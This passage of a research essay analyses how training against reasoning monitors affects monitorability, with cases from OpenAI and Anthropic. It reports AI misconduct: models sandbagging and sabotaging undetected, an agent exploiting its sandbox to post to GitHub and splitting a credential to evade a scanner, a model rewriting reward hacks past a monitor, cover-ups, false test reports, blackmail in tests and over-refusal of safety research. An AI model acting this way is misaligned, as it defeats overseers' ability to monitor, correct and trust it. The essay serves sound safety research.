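The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%, while the average share of bad outputs fell only from 87% to 79%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the monitor would have flagged roughly 160 bad ones before and 670 after. Someone who read only the flags would have thought the model had become four times worse, when it had improved slightly.

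The method makes failures easier to label but does not fix most of them. Its greater value may be the description, because a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini regardless of quality can fix the reward. The method requires a second training run, and it produced false positives among models trained on correct rewards, mainly in the judging task.

Another proposal is to reward traces for being informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that optimisation against a monitor need not destroy monitorability. It measures how much a trace *Z* reveals about the output *O*, given the prompt *X*. If *Y* is the property that the monitor wants to detect, then

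I(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + I(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left-hand side is what training rewards, and the first term on the right is what the monitor needs. The paper reasons that if training only adds information about the output and never removes any, no property can become harder to detect. That assumption carries most of the argument. Without it, a trace could reveal more about the code the agent wrote and less about whether its test report was true, and the total would still rise.

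### Control over the reasoning text

Training can reinforce silent traces only if the model sometimes produces them, and whether it does may depend on how well it can control its reasoning. Researchers measure this *controllability* by asking a model to write its reasoning in a particular way and checking whether it does. Low controllability had been one reason to trust reasoning monitors.

GPT-6 Astra weakened that reason. The news site Forkast gives its controllability as 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, confirms that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

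In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag unnoticed and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, such as false test reports.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it is more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. But ability also matters to a developer who penalises flagged traces, because it affects how often the model produces concealed failures that training can reinforce.

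Nobody has shown that training on flagged traces caused the change in Astra. Forkast connects Astra's less readable traces to a new architecture in which the model repeats some of its computation internally. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), this design alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and take the technique further, not that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. The Anthropic result on backdoors comes from a model released in early 2025, and a model with Astra's control over its reasoning might not fail in the same way.

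### Fine-tuning on cleaned traces

Supervised fine-tuning avoids scoring the model's own attempts, but it requires choosing which traces to imitate. *STAR-S* (2026) uses a detector, in this case a moderation model, to help make that choice. Each training example begins with flawed reasoning, continues with a correction based on safety rules and ends with a response. The moderation model keeps only examples that end by refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one. Training then teaches the model to produce the correction and the response, but not the flawed opening. The fine-tuned model generates the examples for the next round.

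This method works for an open failure, where the trace contains a flawed sentence to correct. A silent trace has no such sentence, so an editor would have to write the missing thought. The method therefore suits the failures that are already easiest to label.

Choosing examples by their response also reveals little about the reasoning that led to it. *HarmThoughts* (2026) warns that two traces can reach similar safe-looking answers through very different reasoning, and that training on outputs alone may let unsafe reasoning persist. Checking each step is harder. On the benchmark, both language-model judges and probes became much less accurate when they had to identify more specific kinds of harmful reasoning, although fine-tuning the monitors for this helped substantially.

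Training on cleaned traces can also reduce a model's ability, so a developer could not treat fewer failures after such training as pure gain. *Beyond SFT* reports that the safety dataset STAR-1 largely preserved results on competition mathematics but lowered them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Two other datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, left models far below their original reasoning scores.

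Deleting bad examples from the training data may do very little to remove unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment in which researchers took a Gemini 3 Flash model that had completed only its initial training and fine-tuned it on responses to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly published model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the fine-tuned model tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers instead used the responses from Olmo's training data.

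They then changed only the responses that seemed most relevant. For the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date, replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates. Dropping those prompts instead had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play.

One possible explanation is a form of selection bias, in which the filter removes the obvious examples but misses milder ones that still teach the model the behaviour. Another is that the model infers from the remaining examples what sort of assistant it is meant to be, and behaves accordingly. The researchers could not tell which was right. Either way, finding no flagged examples in the training data is poor evidence that training on it will not produce the failure.

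For a failure-labelled log, this favours writing corrected traces over discarding flagged ones. But the successful replacements came from other models that lacked the traits, and the trained model's scores tended to follow those of whichever model had written its examples. If a developer asks the failing model, or a close relative, to write the corrections, they may contain the same failure. Redwood Research has a related concern that if a company accidentally grades a model's reasoning, and developers then use that model's traces to teach later models how to reason, the later models may inherit some of the traces' obscurity.

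The experiments were informal, and automated raters scored the results. Blackmail is also a doubtful test, because Olmo itself almost never recognised the opportunity for it. Still, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concludes that most of Gemini's safety-related traits come from its initial training combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

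None of these studies directly tests whether cleaned traces can make reasoning look good while the behaviour stays the same, but an experiment by Yan and Hewitt suggests that they can. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from models trained on the flawed rewards to models without that training, which then wrote the output. In the length task, traces that never stated the flawed aim led to over-long answers about as often as traces that did. A reviewer could approve a trace that omits the aim as a good example, and a model that imitated it might learn the failure along with the reasoning. A direct test would remove the admissions from a set of traces, leave the false reports in place, fine-tune a model on the result and check its reports against the command records to count the false ones.

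### Inoculation prompting

An alternative is to leave the bad examples in the training data and change the instructions that come with them. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then removed it when they used the model. They hypothesise that a model trained to misbehave on request is less likely to learn to misbehave without being asked. For the coding agent, the added request might be to report that tests passed whether or not it had run them.

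The method was tested on four kinds of flawed training data: programs written to pass only a visible test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern in the ratings, mathematics answers that always praised the user, and toxic replies from an online forum. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings and mostly preserved the skills that the data was meant to teach. In the programming test, every program in the training data had this flaw, but with two of the four instructions tested, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before.

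This approach is unusually well suited to deployment logs because the developer has to know what the failure is, but not which unflagged traces conceal it. The developer could therefore add the same instruction to all the unflagged traces before training a model to imitate them. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in their settings when they added such instructions to clean data, though one model became worse at following instructions in general.

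Having to know the failure in advance is a serious limit, because a developer who learns about failures from a log knows mainly the ones that detectors catch. The method also depends on wording. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much worse. Instructions generally worked better if they made the model misbehave before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Models that refuse harmful requests may therefore be harder to inoculate. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly for this reason, and that finding a stronger instruction took ten rephrasings.

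Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Anthropic has reported some evidence from reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites the company's report that inoculation reduced *emergent misalignment* by 75 to 90% in its production setting. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training a model on a narrow kind of misconduct. Anthropic also said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

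However, the model may still be capable of the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code after telling them to be malicious and evil. The models behaved well with no special instruction, but a short prompt telling them they were evil easily brought the misconduct back. Prompts about writing code also did so to some degree, including one that said the model writes secure code.

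*Conditional misalignment* finds the same weakness in other common remedies, such as mixing in good data or adding safety training afterwards. These reduce misconduct in ordinary contexts but may leave it in contexts that resemble the original training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers inoculated a model at an earlier stage of training. Even a negated version of the instruction often brought the unwanted behaviour back, though the effect's strength varied widely between runs.

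Later versions have reduced the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared a more selective method with the ordinary one, using six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The selective method let less of the trait through in all 36 comparisons, with a statistically clear difference in 33. The model still showed the trait when asked for it in the right words. In one test of writing in capital letters, it scored 90.6 out of 100 under the original instruction and 14.0 under other requests for capitals.

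A failure that occurs only on rare prompts is harder to measure in real traffic than one spread evenly across all prompts. If an inoculated coding agent gave false test reports only when a user wrote something like the inoculation instruction, such as "just tell me it passes", a random audit might include no such prompt. The developer would have to test the agent on prompts like these and compare its reports with the commands it ran.

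## Cases from the training of released models

Developers have good reason not to deliberately penalise reasoning traces in a model they plan to release. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed traces to the reward by mistake, and both have fixed models after seeing them fail in real use.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders could read the reasoning traces in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. These graders are language models whose scores feed into the reward. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

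Access to a trace may not affect a grader's grades, so OpenAI compared graders that had access to the traces with graders that did not. Graders with access agreed with those without it about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI therefore could not distinguish any effect of the traces from that of rewording a prompt.

OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the traces hidden, and found the score unaffected, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded traces on purpose to see how much grading it would take to change them. Nearly all of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning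 sounded, did not change substantially. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have done much damage.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. OpenAI had shared a draft with Redwood and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. OpenAI's checks rule out a large and obvious effect, which one could reasonably have feared before seeing the evidence.

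The comparisons are less informative about small effects. If two graders who can't see the trace disagree 3% of the time because of wording, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changes 1% of scores. A small bias might still matter over a very long training run. The deliberate grading experiments are good evidence about the properties they covered, but Redwood expects different properties of reasoning to change at different speeds. The reviewer also thought the case looked reasonable to a reader who trusted OpenAI on the missing details, but would not convince one who suspected selective reporting.

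### A rare admission that training could remove

Redwood describes a scenario that would fit all the published evidence. In 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, the model mentions in its trace that it has power-seeking goals. The grader gives those attempts a lower score and otherwise ignores the trace. The model gradually learns to leave out such remarks, but its reasoning stays the same in every other important respect.

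Out of 10 million attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader would score 150,000, and 150 of those would contain the admission. As a share of all attempts, that is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

The review prints this product as 1.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is ten times too high. That figure is correct for another case in the review, where seeing the trace changes 1% of the affected grader's scores.

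OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss the effect. Suppose it covered 10,000 attempts and the graders disagreed on 3% of them, or about 300, because of wording alone. The admissions would add about ten disagreements, which is less than the 17 or so by which the total would typically vary by chance.

The monitorability score would hardly change either. Suppose it is based partly on 5,000 transcripts that contain misbehaviour, of which the monitor catches 4,500. At a rate of 0.1%, five of the 5,000 would contain the admission. Even if the monitor caught all five only because of the admission, losing it would lower recall from 90% to 89.9%. The real change could well be zero, since a monitor doesn't need a remark about power to detect that a model cheated on a coding task.

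It is harder to say whether so few penalties would change the model, because that depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood supposes that the run might have used ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A share of 1.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> would then be 1.5 billion tokens, and the reviewer thinks it plausible that even this fraction of the run exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. For the rare admissions, the corrected share gives 150 million tokens. That makes the comparison less worrying but doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's experiments did not measure how quickly a model stops making rare admissions.

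The effect would also depend on which tasks the grader scored. If it scored a random 1.5% of all attempts, 98.5% of admissions would go unpenalised. Under the earlier formula for the best mix of behaviours, a pressure *t* of 10 and a penalty of 1 would then make admissions only about 14% rarer. But if the grader scored every attempt at one kind of task, the same pressure and penalty would make admissions on that task more than 20,000 times rarer. It would remain unclear whether admissions would also become rarer on other tasks.

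The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training made these models suppress such concerning statements. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. If a model had mentioned power-seeking goals once in a thousand attempts, someone reading the transcripts might well have noticed.

Even in this scenario, Redwood expects that the model's traces would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. Later deployment logs would contain no admissions of this kind, and a reader could mistake the effect of the grading for good character. Future models trained partly on this model's outputs might also pick up its misalignment. But Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, since imitation of older models and spillover from penalties on outputs may do more to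 make reasoning unreliable.

### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models. Anthropic did not know how much the exposure had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

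Anthropic said in its risk report on Opus 4.6 that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look any particular way. The later disclosure means that this was the company's intention, but some of its training code did something else.

Redwood argued that the errors revealed inadequate processes. An earlier mistake had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been open to oversight too, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood suggested that someone inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of examples contain a trace, the chance that 100 of them include at least one is

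1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup> = 99.98%.

If an error affects 0.01% of examples, the inspector has only a 1% chance of finding an affected one, and would need about 30,000 examples to raise that chance to 95%. Redwood therefore also proposed an automatic test that changes only the trace in a stored attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

Redwood estimated in the post that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It acknowledged that it was speculating about how Anthropic works, and that Anthropic may have taken more care elsewhere because its safety case didn't rely much on readable reasoning. Redwood also praised OpenAI, which had not yet made its own disclosure, for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of the reward.

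Exposure matters only if it affects the score. A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that it probably had no effect here, because success at these tasks depends on the result, not on what the model thought. Someone replied that developers often include general rules of conduct in a reward model's instructions, and that even a reward model meant to judge only task completion might give a lower score for a stated intention to cheat. This is possible under Anthropic's account, because the code that received traces included *preference models*, which are trained to judge which of several answers is better.

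In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The exposure may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also generally more capable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models mainly because Claude sometimes thinks in its answers, where training does apply pressure, rather than because of the exposure.

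The problem persisted in later models. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to reduce this to below 0.1%.

Anthropic disclosed one other way traces had influenced Mythos Preview's training. Some of its fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, which the company had screened with filters that could read the reasoning. Those models had learned from still older ones in a similar way, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If later models inherit the habit of leaving such content out, correcting the reward code won't remove it.

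### Anthropic's repair of Mythos Preview

Anthropic also changed Mythos Preview's training because of failures it saw when staff began using the model. Early versions sometimes took drastic measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases they appeared to cover this up. Anthropic added training environments that tempt the model to gain extra permissions, delete or damage things to get past an obstacle, or go far beyond what the user asked, and that penalise it for doing so. Some begin after the misconduct has happened, so that the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

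This design reduces the incentive to conceal failures. The new environments reward the model only for avoiding misconduct, not for completing the task, so it earns no more by hiding a violation than by avoiding one. Other parts of training still reward task completion, however. Anthropic also deliberately made the environments unlike its evaluations and did not try to reproduce the settings where the failures had occurred, so any improvement in those settings would suggest that the training had generalised.

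All the severe incidents of this kind that Anthropic observed involved model versions from before some of its most effective training changes. That is encouraging, but the final model also differed from the early versions in other ways. Anthropic was separately correcting errors in existing environments, for example, and those errors might have contributed to the misconduct.

Anthropic sometimes looks for the cause of a failure instead of training on examples of it. When a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the company traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the model to react to certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without adding any safety research examples. This kind of fix depends less on whether the labelled failures are representative, provided the unlabelled failures have the same cause.

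Training on failed sessions also carries a practical risk, because the text includes the misconduct. Webull reports that a bug in Mythos 5's training data directly taught the model some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed the problem during training.

Anthropic measured the recall of the monitor used to detect failures during training, using realistic examples of *reward hacks*, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe. It did not reliably detect some hacks that, like false test reports, look like successes to anyone who reads only the result. In some of these, the model completed only the graded part of a task, and in one it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

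Mythos Preview then rewrote detected hacks to make them less obvious. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. After up to ten rounds of five variants each, with the model able to read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor. The result is another reason not to start doing so, although ordinary reinforcement learning would provide only a score, without the monitor's reasoning.

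### OpenAI's repair of a long-running agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company changed an internal model and its safeguards after catching failures. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not covered.

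In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results on GitHub. In another, it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them as the program ran. It said in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

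OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the observed failures. It found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. Earlier controls had checked each action separately, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that led to a forbidden result. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it, and gave users more ways to inspect what the agent had done.

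OpenAI then replayed a small set of environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop, which did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

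The replay tested the new safeguards on situations that had already led to failures. OpenAI did not publish the number of environments or the share of actions caught. If the set had contained 20 serious attempts and the monitor had caught them all, it could still plausibly miss up to 14% of similar attempts. OpenAI reported no separate test on kinds of failure it had not yet seen. Renewed use could have revealed some new kinds, but only if the monitor or a user recognised them. OpenAI found, without giving figures, that improvement on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the repair had some effect beyond those tests.

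Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but argued that OpenAI had mostly become better at catching the attempts, without removing the model's motivation to make them. He doubted that forgetting instructions was the main cause, since the model had knowingly worked around restrictions. He also asked why the previous safeguards had caught the incidents only afterwards, and how the new ones would catch behaviour that nobody anticipated. He thought abandoning the training run may be the right response if such failures are frequent, because further correction could teach the model to hide its misalignment.

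His criticism doesn't establish that this happened. Later failures at OpenAI, such as the October 2026 cases in which agents weakened their monitors, don't establish it either, because OpenAI has not traced them to this repair.

### Comparisons the companies did not make

A fall in failures after a repair is hard to interpret without running the unrepaired model for comparison. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of its runs in each of 1,000 environments. A developer runs each environment once, selects the 100 or so in which the agent misbehaved, and runs those again. The agent will misbehave in about ten, a fall of 90%, even if it has not changed. OpenAI notes that its replays would not always reproduce the original misconduct, partly because of this kind of randomness. To measure the effect of a repair, a developer would have to replay the same environments several times with both the old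 and the new model.

Anthropic develops repairs against a simpler evaluation that recreates the problem and holds back its outer layer of monitoring and audits, as some researchers advise. But that layer also finds many of the problems that Anthropic decides to repair, so a failure it can't detect won't prompt a repair or count against one.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment of a later model came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Examining a model's internal workings can reveal more. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that do this indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, without writing this in its reasoning.

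OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to a proper comparison, since it compared two versions of the same model. But the comparison used monitorability scores, which could stay the same even if the original training had removed a rare admission.
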